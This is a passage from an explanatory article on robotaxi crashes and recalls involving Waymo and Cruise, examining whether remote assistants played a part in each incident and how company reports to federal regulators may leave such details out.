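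In the NTSB's account, the first remote action came after the impact, when a remote assistant in Novi, where the assistant in the Austin case was also located, called 911. The assistant later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. The investigation is still open, but remote assistance probably could not have prevented the collision. At 17 mph a car travels about 25 feet every second, and even a prompt answer takes a few seconds, so the car's own software had to detect the child and brake. On the public evidence, this case belongs in none of the four grades, because the remote assistant did what they were supposed to do.

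### The car that dragged a pedestrian

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, is harder to classify from memory because it led to so much criticism of the whole company. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. In its recall report the following month, Cruise blamed collision detection software that could make a car pull out of traffic after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. That makes the dragging a software failure rather than the result of a wrong remote instruction.

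More remote involvement might have helped. If the car had been required to stay still after any crash until a remote assistant had looked at the cameras, someone would have had a chance to notice the person underneath. The Waymo in Santa Monica stopped in its lane and moved to the curb only after a remote assistant directed it there. A rule like this would make cars block the road for longer after minor bumps, but that seems a small drawback.

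The crash also showed that companies can leave important facts out of the federal reports. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A company could more easily omit a remote assistant's answer, which only its own staff know about, than the worst part of a crash that emergency crews attended.

### Recalls over construction zones, closed lanes and police signals

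Remote staff play a small but puzzling role in Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed its software, which had failed to recognize the zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

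Remote assistance comes up only under the remedy. Besides updating the software, Waymo made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This suggests that its remote staff previously could not do enough to help a car already inside one. It does not show that they had given bad advice or responded late. Waymo did not explain the new capability, which could be anything from an automatic alert to a new way of guiding the car out.

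Waymo's cars returned to freeways on June 25, and more of them entered closed lanes in the fall. Rivers reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came just after a November 6 software update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes. The summer's remedy had not stopped cars from entering them. These incidents are little evidence of how well the added remote help worked, because it was for cars that had already entered. Judging that help would require knowing how long cars stayed in the closed lanes before and after it was added.

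On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. It has no final remedy yet and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. California had already banned the cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins mentions any part played by remote staff.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a police officer or other person directs traffic. The cars could stop correctly at an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo completed the software update on November 6.

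To a bystander, this would look much like the Austin school bus case, since a car stopped as the law required and then drove off too soon. An officer disappearing behind a truck is also ambiguous enough that a Waymo might request confirmation from a remote assistant. Neither news account describes such a request, and Waymo responded by changing the software, so a software fault is the better explanation for now. If the collision met the reporting criteria, Waymo also had to file a crash report. The operator field would probably read "None" whether or not the car requested confirmation, but the narrative could show whether it did so before moving.
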